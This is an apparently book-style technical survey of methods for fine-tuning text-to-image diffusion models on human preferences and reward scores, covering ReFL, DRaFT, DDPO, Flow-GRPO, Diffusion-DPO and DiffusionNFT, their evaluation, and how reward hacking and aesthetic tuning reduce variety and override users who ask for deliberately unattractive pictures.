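A reward model can rank finished pictures, but to improve the image model itself, developers have to change its weights so that it makes well-rated pictures more often. Researchers have found several ways to do this since 2023. Some need a reward model, some work with any program that can score a picture, and some use people's recorded choices directly.

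### The first attempt

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, first fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on human judgments to make its pictures follow prompts more faithfully, not to make them look better. They wrote about 2,700 prompts that asked for a number of objects, a colour, a background or a combination of these, such as "two green dogs on the table". Stable Diffusion 1.5 made about 27,500 pictures from these prompts, and labellers marked each one as good or bad. They marked 70 percent of the pictures for colour prompts as good, but only 34 percent of those for counting prompts.

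A small reward model then learned to predict these marks. As an extra exercise, it had to pick the original prompt from a list of altered ones, for example "red dog" among "blue dog" and "green dog". Finally, Lee and colleagues trained the image model on its own pictures, weighted by their reward $r$. With the usual squared error standing in for the probability of a picture, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{own}}\left[r(x_0,y)\,\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y)\rVert^2\right] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{web}}\left[\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y)\rVert^2\right]$$

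A picture with a reward of 0.9 counts nine times as much in training as one with a reward of 0.1. The second term is ordinary training on captioned web pictures, which keeps the model's own pictures realistic. FID rose from 13.97 to 16.76 with the web pictures and some extra unlabelled ones, and to 26.59 without them.

This method is simple, but training on a bad picture with a reward of 0.1 still makes the model more likely to produce similar pictures, only less strongly than training on a good one. The later methods all push the model away from bad pictures or directly towards higher scores.

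### Passing gradients back from the reward model

A reward model is a neural network, so a program can calculate how to change each pixel of a picture to raise its score. Backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, can extend this calculation back through the decoder and into the denoising network. The result is a gradient, which gives the direction to change each weight to raise the score.

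Xu and colleagues used this idea in ReFL, short for reward feedback learning. They noticed that ImageReward's scores didn't separate good pictures from bad ones during the first 15 of 40 denoising steps, but usually did after step 30. ReFL therefore denoises without keeping any records until it reaches a random step among the last ten. It records only that step, predicts the finished picture directly from there, scores the prediction, and sends the gradient back through the recorded step. Like Lee and colleagues, they mixed in ordinary training on web pictures.

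Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) introduced DRaFT in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*. The method sends the gradient back through all 50 steps of sampling. This takes a lot of memory because backpropagation uses the intermediate results of every step, so they stored only the latent at each step and recomputed the rest. They also froze the original weights and trained LoRA weights, a small set of additional numbers that adjust each layer. Developers can later scale these down for a result between the original model and the tuned one.

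Surprisingly, DRaFT worked better when gradients passed through fewer denoising steps. Gradients tend to grow out of control over many steps, and sending them through only the last step gave the best reward for the amount of computation used. Because the same network performs every step, training it on the last one still changed the whole process. Xu and colleagues had found that training on the last step alone was unstable and gave bad results, so the outcome evidently depends on other details of the training.

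The best number of steps to record isn't settled for newer models either. In *Diffusion-DRF* (2026), which fine-tunes a video model, going from one recorded step to four raised the overall score from 53.16 to 55.38 and peak memory from 56 to 75 gigabytes. The gain from the fourth step was hardly larger than the random variation between runs. *Reward Score Matching* (2026) describes the memory needed to record the full chain as prohibitive for large models.

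Gradients make training very efficient when they are available. DRaFT raised the LAION-Aesthetics score more than 200 times faster than the reinforcement learning method described next. But every part of the reward has to be differentiable, meaning that a small change to the picture must produce a small, calculable change in the score. This rules out a program that counts detected objects and returns "right" or "wrong", but allows the use of an object detector's confidence, which Clark and colleagues used to remove people from pictures of a farmers' market.

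### Reinforcement learning over denoising steps

Reinforcement learning needs only a score for each picture. The model makes pictures, a program scores them, and training makes the choices that led to the good ones more likely. This requires the probability of each choice, but the probability that a diffusion model would make a particular finished picture is hard to calculate.

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, got round this by treating each denoising step as a separate choice. In the sampler from Ho and colleagues, a step moves the picture to a mean set by the network and then adds a little random noise. The probability of where it lands is a bell curve around that mean, which is easy to calculate. Their method, DDPO, changes the weights in the direction

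$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x_0,y)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,y)\right]$$

Suppose random noise nudges a half-formed picture of a dog towards including a chessboard, and the finished picture scores well. Training then shifts the network's predicted means in the direction the noise moved the picture, so later predictions favour a chessboard without relying on chance.

Black and colleagues tested DDPO on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with several rewards, including file size, which hardly any caption mentions. In another test, a vision-language model described each picture, and the reward was the similarity between the description and the prompt. The prompts combined 45 animals with riding a bike, playing chess or washing dishes. The original model never produced a correct picture for "a dolphin riding a bike", so if it had trained on that prompt alone, it would have had no successes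 to learn from. Its pictures of the dolphin improved because it learned from prompts with easier animals. The tuned model also handled activities that weren't in the training prompts, such as taking an exam, but nearly all its pictures became more cartoon-like.

Flow-matching models pose a further problem, because they usually add no fresh noise during sampling. Given the same starting grid, they always make the same picture, so there are no choices to reinforce. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, add noise at every step and correct the direction of movement so that, in theory, the pictures at every noise level have the same distribution as before. The training then runs in a loop:

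1. Make a group of pictures from one prompt and store all the steps.
2. Score the finished pictures.
3. Compare each score with the rest of the group.
4. Make the steps behind above-average pictures more probable and those behind below-average pictures less probable, with a limit on how far one update can go.
5. Repeat with the updated model.

The comparison in step 3 gives each picture an advantage,

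$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

For counting prompts, the reward is 1 minus the relative error. If the prompt is "four giraffes" and four pictures show 4, 3, 2 and 5 giraffes, their rewards are 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.75. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.18, so the advantages are 1.41, 0, −1.41 and 0. Training then makes the model more likely to generate pictures like the first and less likely to generate pictures like the third. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes essentially the same loop as a general method for flow models.

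Liu and colleagues also penalise the tuned model for moving away from the original. This KL penalty grows with the squared difference between the directions the two models predict, and it guards against reward hacking and loss of variety.

Making all these pictures takes a lot of computation. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that every update needs fresh samples from the current model, and that developers also have to keep several large networks running. Liu and colleagues reduced the computation by making training pictures with 10 denoising steps instead of the 40 used after training. The pictures were rougher, but training was more than four times as fast and the final reward was no lower.

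The loop also wastes information. *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that every denoising step gets the same advantage. If the prompt asked for four giraffes and an early step added a fifth, the later steps that only drew its spots are penalized equally.

### Training directly on pairs

Diffusion-DPO trains on recorded choices between two pictures, without a separate reward model or new pictures. It uses direct preference optimization, a method developed for language models, and treats the image model as its own reward model. A picture's implied reward is high if its probability is higher under the tuned model than under the reference model, a frozen copy of the original. Putting that reward into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss for each recorded choice.

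The probabilities are again too hard to calculate, so the method replaces them with squared errors at guessing noise. Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*, and *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) both set out the resulting loss. Let $e_\theta^+$ and $e_{\text{ref}}^+$ be the errors of the tuned model and the reference on a noisy copy of the preferred picture, and $e_\theta^-$ and $e_{\text{ref}}^-$ their errors on the rejected one. Then

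$$L = -\ln \sigma\left(-k\left[(e_\theta^+ - e_{\text{ref}}^+) - (e_\theta^- - e_{\text{ref}}^-)\right]\right), \qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

The factor $k$ combines the number of denoising steps, a weight for the noise level, and a setting for how closely the model should stick to the reference.

Suppose that $k$ is 100. On the preferred picture, the tuned model has an error of 0.10 and the reference 0.12. On the rejected picture, the errors are 0.15 and 0.14. The bracket is (0.10 − 0.12) − (0.15 − 0.14) = −0.03, so the loss is $-\ln\sigma(3)$, or about 0.05. At the start of training, the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. Because the loss on this pair is now much lower, further training on it would change the model little.

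The formula depends only on the difference between the two pictures. If the tuned model's errors were 0.13 and 0.18 instead, it would be worse than the reference on both pictures, but the bracket would still be −0.03 and the loss would be the same. The loss can therefore fall without the model getting better at making the pictures people preferred.

Diffusion-DPO takes little compute, since each update needs only a few passes through two networks, but it needs many choices between pictures. Jiang and colleagues trained on the second version of Pick-a-Pic, which has about 900,000 pairs from 58,000 prompts. The pictures are fixed in advance, so a new model mostly learns from older models' mistakes. In a toy experiment with eight clusters of points, Jiang and colleagues found that long training made the model overfit and lose some of the variety it should have kept.

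They tune the model only briefly and exaggerate the change during sampling, much as guidance exaggerates the effect of a prompt. In one version, they train one copy of the model on preferred pictures and another on rejected ones, then add a multiple of the difference between the two copies' predictions to the original model's prediction. They report better reward scores, better FID and more variety than with Diffusion-DPO, but the sampler has to run several networks at every step. Their main measure is how often reward models score the tuned model's picture above the original's. One of these reward models, PickScore, was trained on an earlier version of the same collection of choices.

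### Returning to ordinary training

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, combine new pictures with something close to the original training task. Their method makes a group of pictures for each prompt, 24 in their experiments, and scores them. It converts each score into a number $r$ from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means average for the group. Then it adds noise to the finished pictures, as in ordinary training, and has the network predict the direction $v$ from picture to noise. The loss is

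$$L = r\,\lVert v^+ - v\rVert^2 + (1-r)\,\lVert v^- - v\rVert^2$$

In the simplest setting, $v^+$ is the network's prediction $v_\theta$, and $v^-$ is its mirror image, $2v_{\text{old}} - v_\theta$, where $v_{\text{old}}$ is the prediction of the model that made the pictures. Training on a good picture moves $v_\theta$ towards $v$, while training on a bad one moves $v^-$ towards $v$, which moves $v_\theta$ in the opposite direction.

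Suppose a picture is just a single number, the old prediction is 0, and the correct direction is 1. The loss is then lowest when the new prediction is $2r-1$. The prediction moves to 1 for a perfect picture ($r=1$) and to 0.5 for one with $r=0.75$. It stays at 0 for an average picture ($r=0.5$) and moves to −1 for the worst ($r=0$). Without the second term in the loss, the rewards collapsed almost immediately.

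The method needs only finished pictures and their scores, so developers can use any sampler and don't have to store denoising steps. Zheng and colleagues found it 3 to 25 times faster than Flow-GRPO when training on a single reward. The tuned model also no longer needs classifier-free guidance, which requires a second pass through the network at every step. *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) extends the approach to models that predict an average direction over a longer stretch of the path.

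### What people preferred

The first tests with human raters compared tuned versions of Stable Diffusion with the originals. These tests are old, but they show how much the result depends on the question the raters were asked.

Lee and colleagues compared their tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the original on 120 prompts, half of them about objects absent from their labelled data. Nine raters judged the pictures. For 50 percent of the prompts, at least seven of the nine said the tuned model matched the prompt better. At least seven preferred the original's image quality for 15 percent of the prompts, and the tuned model's for 10 percent. Tuning improved faithfulness but reduced quality somewhat, and some of the tuned model's pictures were oversaturated or repeated the same object.

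Xu and colleagues had people rank pictures from several methods by overall preference, under the same kind of guidelines as ImageReward's annotators. All the methods started from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used ImageReward. The table shows how often people preferred the tuned model to the original:

| Method | 466 prompts from real users | 90 difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ReFL | 58.8% | 58.5% |
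| Filtering the training data | 55.2% | 51.7% |
| RAFT, one round | 49.9% | 42.3% |
| Weighting by reward | 39.5% | 43.3% |
| RAFT, three rounds | 21.0% | 26.2% |

If each prompt counts as one comparison, the margin of error is about 4.5 points for the first column and 10 for the second, so only the first column gives clear evidence for ReFL. Its 58.8 percent equals about 62 Elo points. That is a useful gain from a short extra training run, but it is smaller than Stable Diffusion 2.1's 93-point lead over version 1.5 in the public vote, though that vote had different voters and prompts.

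Weighting by reward worked well for Lee and colleagues but made the model worse for Xu and colleagues, who blame the bad pictures that still get some weight. The studies also differed in that Lee and colleagues used short prompts and asked raters about faithfulness, while Xu and colleagues used more varied prompts from real users and asked about overall preference.

RAFT repeatedly generates pictures, keeps those with the highest reward and trains the model on them. The model got much worse with each round because it overfitted to its own pictures.

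### Better looks or better faithfulness

The newer methods have larger reported gains, but the evidence for them is mostly automatic scores. Zheng and colleagues evaluated three versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium that Flow-GRPO had trained on different rewards. Bold marks the score that served as the reward:

| Reward used in training | GenEval | Text accuracy | PickScore | LAION-Aesthetics |
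|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 0.59 | 22.34 | 5.36 |
| GenEval | **0.95** | 0.66 | 22.51 | 5.32 |
| Text accuracy | 0.66 | **0.92** | 22.41 | 5.32 |
| PickScore | 0.54 | 0.68 | **23.50** | 5.90 |

Each model improved most at what its reward measured. Training on GenEval made pictures far more faithful to the prompt but hardly changed the scores for looks. Training on PickScore, a proxy for human preference, raised the scores for looks but lowered the GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.54. Preference fine-tuning can therefore improve a model on one measure and worsen it on another, so a developer who wants the right number of giraffes in a picture needs a reward that measures object counts.

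The bold figures need the most caution because the same program both trained and tested the model. The GenEval program also makes many mistakes on pictures from newer models, so part of the rise from 0.63 to 0.95 may come from the model learning to draw pictures that the program reads correctly.

Much of the gain does seem real, however. Liu and colleagues tested the GenEval-trained model on T2I-CompBench++, another test of faithfulness with quite different objects and relations. Its score for positions in the plane of the picture rose from 0.285 to 0.545, and its score for numbers of objects from 0.593 to 0.675. Texture fell slightly, from 0.734 to 0.724. Counting also improved for groups larger than those used in training. When the model was trained on groups of two to four objects, its accuracy for five or six rose from 0.13 to 0.48, though it still got the number wrong about half the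 time.

DiffusionNFT's best-known result is a rise in GenEval score from 0.24 to 0.98 in about 1,000 training steps. The model scored 0.24 without guidance, and nobody would use it that way in practice. With guidance, the same model starts at 0.63, so the useful gain is 0.35. Zheng and colleagues also trained a version on five rewards together and tested it on three scores left out of training. All three improved, with ImageReward, for example, rising from 0.85 to 1.49. These gains are better evidence than gains on scores used in training, but the three held-out scorers learned from human judgments similar to those behind the training rewards and may share the same biases.

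Clark and colleagues' results have the same limitation. They tested DRaFT mainly with HPSv2, which they had also used for training in most cases. But they give one example that anyone can check by eye, the prompt "a raccoon washing dishes". The tuned model almost always drew what the prompt asked for, while the original did so less than half the time.

### Other sources of feedback

Models can also learn from feedback on single pictures rather than pairs. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes Diffusion-KTO, which uses pictures that people liked or disliked. This feedback is easier to collect, since an app could record which pictures users keep.

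Developers can also fine-tune a model without votes. Zheng and colleagues describe an earlier method, DDO, that treats a collection of high-quality pictures as the good examples and the model's own output as the bad ones. DDO achieved excellent FID scores without guidance, but these don't show whether people like the pictures better. The method makes most sense when someone has chosen the collection carefully, because their taste then replaces the votes. It could help fix a fault such as waxy skin, where real photographs are reliably better than generated ones. It would be a poor way to teach counting unless the captions give the right numbers.

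Feedback can also be more specific than an overall preference. Liang and colleagues made Muse's pictures more plausible by training it on pictures with high predicted plausibility, and Ban and colleagues used checklists to reward each requirement of a long prompt separately. *InstructEngine* (2025) instead sorts possible subjects into a detailed list and adds specific preferences to the instructions before generating training pictures to match.

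### Cheaper changes

The simplest alternative to fine-tuning is to make several pictures and keep the best. Lee and colleagues had the original model make 16 pictures per prompt and used their reward model to choose four. Compared with four random pictures, at least seven of nine raters found the selected ones more faithful for 46 percent of the prompts. Fine-tuning had achieved 50 percent. Selection didn't reduce image quality. When the two methods were compared directly, at least seven raters judged the fine-tuned model's pictures more faithful for 20 percent of the prompts and the selected pictures more faithful for 10 percent. On quality, they favored the fine-tuned model for 3 percent and selection for 20 percent.

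Xu and colleagues' results also favour selection over fine-tuning. When ImageReward picked the top pictures from sets of 9, 25 or 64, people preferred its picks to random ones 77.1 percent of the time on average. They preferred pictures from the model fine-tuned with ReFL to those from the original model 58.8 percent of the time. The two tests used different pictures, so these percentages are only roughly comparable.

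Selection requires making extra pictures every time, though, while fine-tuning requires extra computing only once. Choosing four pictures from 16 takes four times the computing of making just four, which matters little to a designer working on one book cover but a great deal to a company that makes billions of pictures a week. Selection also can't find a picture that the model never makes. A set of 16 has a 99 percent chance of containing at least one correct picture if the model gets the prompt right one time in four, but only a 15 percent chance if it succeeds one time in a hundred. For the dolphin on a bike, the chance was practically zero, and only training helped.

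Rewriting the prompt takes even less compute. In Kamath and colleagues' human evaluation, rewriting brought FLUX.1 dev to about the same level on GenEval as Flow-GRPO's 0.95, without changing the image model. A developer whose users write short prompts should probably try a rewriter first, as long as users can see what it changed.

Better captions address the problem at a more basic level, but a finished model needs a lot of new training to benefit from them. In the GenEval results that Liu and colleagues collected, DALL-E 3, which was trained on detailed synthetic captions, scored 0.43 for position and 0.47 for counting, compared with 0.10 and 0.49 for DALL-E 2. The two systems differ in other ways too, but better captions evidently didn't solve counting. Flow-GRPO, which rewarded correct counts directly, raised its base model's counting score from 0.50 to 0.95.

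Filtering the training data helped a little in Xu and colleagues' test, and Krea's experience suggests that a small, carefully chosen set of pictures can improve colour and texture a lot. Developers can also combine methods, fine-tuning a model to make a good picture more likely on the first attempt, then generating several pictures and choosing among them when a prompt is hard.

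## How preference training can override the user

Fine-tuning a model on a score and using the score to pick the best of several pictures both favour pictures that score highly, even when the score is wrong. The reward model that produces the score learns from a limited set of pictures, and fine-tuning can soon lead the image model to produce pictures unlike any in that set. Reward hacking occurs when the score rises while the pictures get worse by the standard the score is meant to measure. The model doesn't have to intend this, because training reinforces whatever raises the score.

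Some of the damage from preference training is obvious, such as garish colours and broken limbs, but some appears only when a user asks for a picture that most voters wouldn't choose.

### Garish colours and broken rackets

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained DeepSeek's autoregressive model Janus-Pro on several rewards for about 3,000 steps each. The rewards included HPS, the human preference score from Wu and colleagues; an object detector that checks whether the requested things are present; and a language model trained to judge whether a picture matches its prompt.

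Training on HPS gave vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colours, and most of this model's scores collapsed soon after step 1,200. Training on the detector or the language model gave simple scenes with the requested object in the middle, and aesthetic scores fell. Combining HPS with the detector helped somewhat, but the colours stayed too strong. All the trained models also produced impossible structures, such as warped tennis rackets, doubled limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

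To find out why the rewards hadn't prevented this, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures made from the same prompt, one clean and one with such a fault. HPS gave the clean picture the higher score in 53 percent of pairs, no better than chance. The LAION-Aesthetics predictor did so in 42 percent and ImageReward in 68 percent. The detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs, because it still recognizes a racket when the frame is bent.

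Hong and colleagues then built ArtifactReward, which reached 80 percent. It gives an existing vision-language model a picture and a question about whether the picture contains unrealistic faults. The reward is the probability the model assigns to "no". Training changes only the wording of the question, not the model. A program tries a wording on about 200 example pictures, collects the mistakes, has a language model suggest better wordings, and keeps the best ones. The final version lists faults to look for, such as blending errors and irregular lighting, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

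The table shows how GPT-4o rated pictures from two sizes of Janus-Pro on WISE, a test whose prompts require general knowledge. Higher is better.

| Model and reward | Match to the prompt | Realism | Looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, untrained | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 |
| Small, HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 |
| Small, HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.300 | 0.576 | 0.547 |
| Large, untrained | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
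| Large, HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| Large, HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |

In the large model, training with HPS improved looks but reduced realism and the match to the prompt, a clear case of reward hacking. In the small model, all three ratings rose. A weak model may gain more from preference training than it loses, even if its colours become too strong. Adding ArtifactReward raised realism in both models but partly reversed the gain in looks, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated colour.

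### How training magnifies a scorer's mistakes

Part of the problem is that Flow-GRPO and similar methods calculate each picture's advantage by dividing by the spread of scores within its group. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) points out that CLIP and HPSv2.1 give very similar scores to pictures from one prompt. Suppose four pictures score 0.300, 0.301, 0.302 and 0.303. Their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as if they had scored 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. A difference of a thousandth is probably noise or a slight bias towards glossy pictures, but training can give it as much weight as the difference between a picture with three giraffes and one with four.

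A scorer whose scores vary more doesn't necessarily solve this. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026), a paper on rewards made of explicit rules, found that HPSv3's scores varied much more during training than PickScore's. Pictures from models trained on single-number rewards like these still got visibly worse as the reward went up.

A more accurate scorer should be harder to exploit. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on its CLIP score alone, which predicts human choices only 60 percent of the time. After 400 steps, the CLIP score had risen 7.3 percent, while two scores for human preference had fallen 2.8 and 4.4 percent.

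Ba and colleagues also argue that prompts differ in how high a score they allow. A foggy street at night may never score as high as a sunlit portrait, so pushing both towards the same target rewards the model for making the street less foggy. They blame a constant target in the training loss, but in the loss they write down, that constant has no effect on the gradient and so can't change what the model learns. Their more convincing point is that ordinary training continues even after a prompt has reached the highest score it allows. Their method generates several pictures for each prompt in advance and uses the best combinations of scores among them as the target.

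### Why the pictures grow alike

Even a perfectly accurate score would make pictures less varied. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, start from reinforcement learning with a reward $r$ and a penalty like Flow-GRPO's, weighted by $\beta$. The ideal solution is known exactly:

$$p^*(x \mid y) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid y)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model. Suppose it draws half its knights in warm light and half in cold light, with rewards of 0.8 and 0.7. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of warm light are $e^{1}$ to 1, so 73 percent of the knights are warm. With $\beta = 0.02$, the odds are $e^{5}$ to 1 and the share is 99.3 percent. If the small lead in reward came from a 60–40 vote, the cold-lit knights that 40 percent of voters preferred would have nearly disappeared. As $\beta$ approaches zero, only the highest-scoring picture remains.

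The penalty also works less well in practice than in the formula. Training can estimate it only from pictures that the model currently makes, so once the model stops making cold knights, the penalty can't pull it back towards them.

Liu and colleagues measured variety with the Vendi score, which can be read as the effective number of different pictures in a set. Training on PickScore lowered it from 79.0 to 36.9 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 72.7 to 36.2 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. With the penalty, the scores were 43.7 and 39.1. Their remedy, DRIFT, trains on pictures with similar rewards, adds noise to the encoded prompt, and rewards each picture for differing from the rest of its group. It reached 44.9 and 44.0 with much higher PickScore results, so it gets more reward for the same loss of variety, but it doesn't restore most of that variety.

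A fall in this score isn't always bad, because some of the original variety may consist of failures that nobody misses. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this ambiguity by testing variety that the prompts ask for. Their 3,200 prompts name different faces, painting styles, layouts, and kinds of light and colour. They trained FLUX.1 dev on HPSv2.1 with Flow-GRPO, with a related method called DanceGRPO, and with their own method, D²-Align:

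| Training | HPSv2.1 score | Style coverage | Similarity of faces | Spread of light and colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.310 | 0.179 | 0.280 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.130 | 0.348 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.044 | 0.391 | 0.168 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.253 | 0.251 | 0.412 |

Style coverage measures how much of a collection of real paintings the generated pictures resemble, relative to a second set of real paintings. Training with Flow-GRPO reduced it by three quarters. The trained model drew nearly the same face for prompts describing different people, and used its standard look where the prompt said "black and white". Its GenEval score fell from 0.663 to 0.517. Twenty people also chose which of five models best delivered the requested variety. For light and colour, they chose the original FLUX.1 dev 26.7 percent of the time, the DanceGRPO version 10.3 percent and the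 Flow-GRPO version 7.7 percent.

D²-Align began when Chen and colleagues noticed that adding "realistic" to the prompt lowered HPSv2.1's score for a glossy picture, bringing it closer to what people thought of it. They replaced the added word with a learned shift in the encoded prompt, then trained the image model on the shifted score. In their results, D²-Align does best in three of the four columns, but its final training lasted only 20 steps, compared with 300 for DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO. SRPO, which they also ran for 20 steps, reached a style coverage of 0.234 without the shift, so shorter training may explain much of the preserved variety.

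### Asking for an unattractive picture

A user may want a picture that most people would vote against. An album cover may need muddy colours, and an anti-war poster shouldn't look cheerful. Guo and colleagues tested whether image models and reward models allow for such requests.

A language model rewrote 300 plain captions from COCO so that each asked for two to four effects that rating guidelines describe as bad, such as poor lighting, clashing colours or a gloomy mood. One rewritten prompt asks for a blurry, noisy, flat-looking pizza. Ten image models then made one picture from each original caption and one from each rewritten prompt.

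For every pair, a large vision-language model judged which picture fitted the rewritten prompt better. Its judgments agreed closely with people's. Guo and colleagues then gave the same prompt and pictures to the reward models. The table shows how often each one gave the higher score to the better-fitting picture, leaving out ties:

| Scorer | Trained on human preferences | Correct |
|---|---|---|
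| BLIP | No | 96.5% |
| CLIP | No | 91.3% |
| PickScore | Yes | 85.1% |
| ImageReward | Yes | 76.2% |
| HPSv2.1 | Yes | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | Yes | 38.1% |

HPSv3 did worse than chance, although it was the best of these at predicting ordinary choices. BLIP, an older network trained to match pictures with text, nearly always got the same prompts right, so their difficulty alone can't explain HPSv3's result. Preference training doesn't have to do this much harm, since PickScore was about as accurate as GPT-5-Chat, which scored 85.3 percent.

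The image models showed the same pattern. DanceFlux is a version of FLUX.1 dev trained further with DanceGRPO on HPSv2.1 and CLIP scores. In about 64 percent of cases, its picture from the rewritten prompt showed the requested effects no better than its picture from the plain caption. Without that further training, FLUX.1 dev succeeded significantly more often. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium was a partial exception. After it was trained on PickScore, its pictures from the rewritten prompts looked more conventionally attractive, but its success rate was not significantly lower.

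Google's Nano Banana is the counterexample. HPSv3 rated its pictures from the rewritten prompts 9.4 points lower on average than those from the plain captions. A large drop is good here because it means the pictures became unattractive as requested. The drop was 3.2 points for FLUX.1 dev and only 1.1 for DanceFlux. FLUX.1 Krea dev, which Krea tuned to its own taste, dropped 4.4 points, the most of the FLUX models tested. A model can therefore go through preference training and still make ugly pictures on request, though Krea also started from a rawer version of FLUX.

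Guo and colleagues repeated the test on real photographs, because generated pictures may keep some polish even when the prompt rules it out. They selected 2,928 photographs that use blur, grain or extreme exposure on purpose from a collection by serious photographers. For each one, an image model generated a clean picture of the same content. Even with a prompt for the unusual style, HPSv3 scored the clean picture an average of 5.9 points higher than the photograph, on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 15. The gap was 13.2 points for photographs imitating damaged film.

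About 10,000 paintings averaged 5.86 points on HPSv3, which would have ranked them tenth among the 12 entries on its ranking of image models. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* got 5.23. HPSv3 predicts which images its annotators would choose, and they might well have passed over *The Scream*, so a low score for a famous painting isn't an error in itself. It becomes a problem when developers use the score to train a model that people will ask for such pictures.

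### Happy faces for angry prompts

Mood is a useful special case because an editing program can change an expression and leave most of the picture alone. Guo and colleagues generated happy faces, edited them to look angry, fearful or sad, and tested whether each scorer rated the edited face higher for a prompt describing the negative emotion. HPSv3 did so 19 percent of the time for anger, 32 percent for fear and 44 percent for sadness, so it usually scored the happy face higher. BLIP did so 96, 79 and 95 percent of the time.

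To test image models, Guo and colleagues wrote 30 neutral prompts and inserted one of four emotions into each. BLIP then rated how clearly the face showed the requested emotion:

| Model | Happy | Angry | Fearful | Sad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 dev | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| DanceFlux | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| FLUX.1 Krea dev | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Nano Banana | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

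DanceFlux depicted happiness better than FLUX.1 dev but did much worse on every other emotion. It often produced a neutral or even cheerful face for prompts about negative emotions. Thirty prompts per emotion is a small sample, but the drop appears in all three negative emotions.

*Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a poster, adds a comparison using prompts with a social message, such as a soldier kneeling under a blood-red sky or a masked child beside a polluted river. FLUX.1 Krea dev kept the social criticism, while DanceFlux turned it into something polished. HPSv3 scored DanceFlux's picture higher in all 20 pairs.

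### Should the default please the majority?

A developer could object that blur and bad light are usually faults, and that a product with millions of users should make pictures most of them like. Guo and colleagues reply that only one of their 12 effects, a lack of clarity, could count as a technical fault, and photographers use even this to show motion or mood. They add that supporting unusual requests needn't make results worse for the majority, since Nano Banana and OpenAI's GPT Image models make both conventional and deliberately ugly pictures well.

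The objection justifies a sharp, appetising picture as the default when the prompt is just "a pizza". It doesn't justify returning the same picture to someone who asked for a blurry pizza in flat light, because that user has already said what they want. Most of Guo and colleagues' evidence concerns such explicit requests, so the objection hardly applies to it.

Guo and colleagues also fear what they call reversed alignment, in which users get used to glossy results and adapt their taste to the model. Their experiments don't test this, since nobody in them uses a model over time. The experiments also don't show how often people ask for unattractive pictures. If such requests are rare, the harm would barely affect an average score like Elo. They suggest letting users set how strongly the general preference applies, which would suit both people who want attractive pictures and people who don't.

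### Rewards that depend on the request

*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a general preference score but adds checks, some of which apply only to prompts that need them.

Their preference score, the Arena reward, is a vision-language model with 27 billion parameters, trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on about 5 million votes. The votes were cast on Arena's site between April 2025 and June 2026 and cover more than 100 image models. To compare rewards learned from different numbers of votes, they trained a copy of an image model with each one, and a judge compared each copy's pictures with the original model's. The copies won more often when the reward had learned from more votes, but the gains were uneven. Their win rate was 0.537 with 10,000 votes, 0.607 with 100,000, 0.611 with 500,000 and 0.642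 with all of them.

The second part is a faithfulness checklist like the ones in *Arena-T2I Hard*, with about 18 questions per prompt. It rewards what is present, which can lead a model to add objects the user didn't ask for. One prompt asked for children's toys that appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, and a model trained with the first two parts added a solid wooden horse. The extra toy probably made it easier to answer yes to the questions about toys.

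The third part, the constraint, therefore asks about things that should be absent, for example whether the picture is free of prominent objects that the prompt didn't request. It would be unfair to apply this to every prompt, because some users welcome additions. A language model first labels each prompt by how much freedom it leaves:

| Label | Example | Share of training prompts |
|---|---|---|
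| Strict | "top down pixel trader space ship with no background" | 31% |
| Neutral | A scene of Seattle in the style of Richard Scarry, with three named features | 44% |
| Open | "cat in red moccasins" | 24% |

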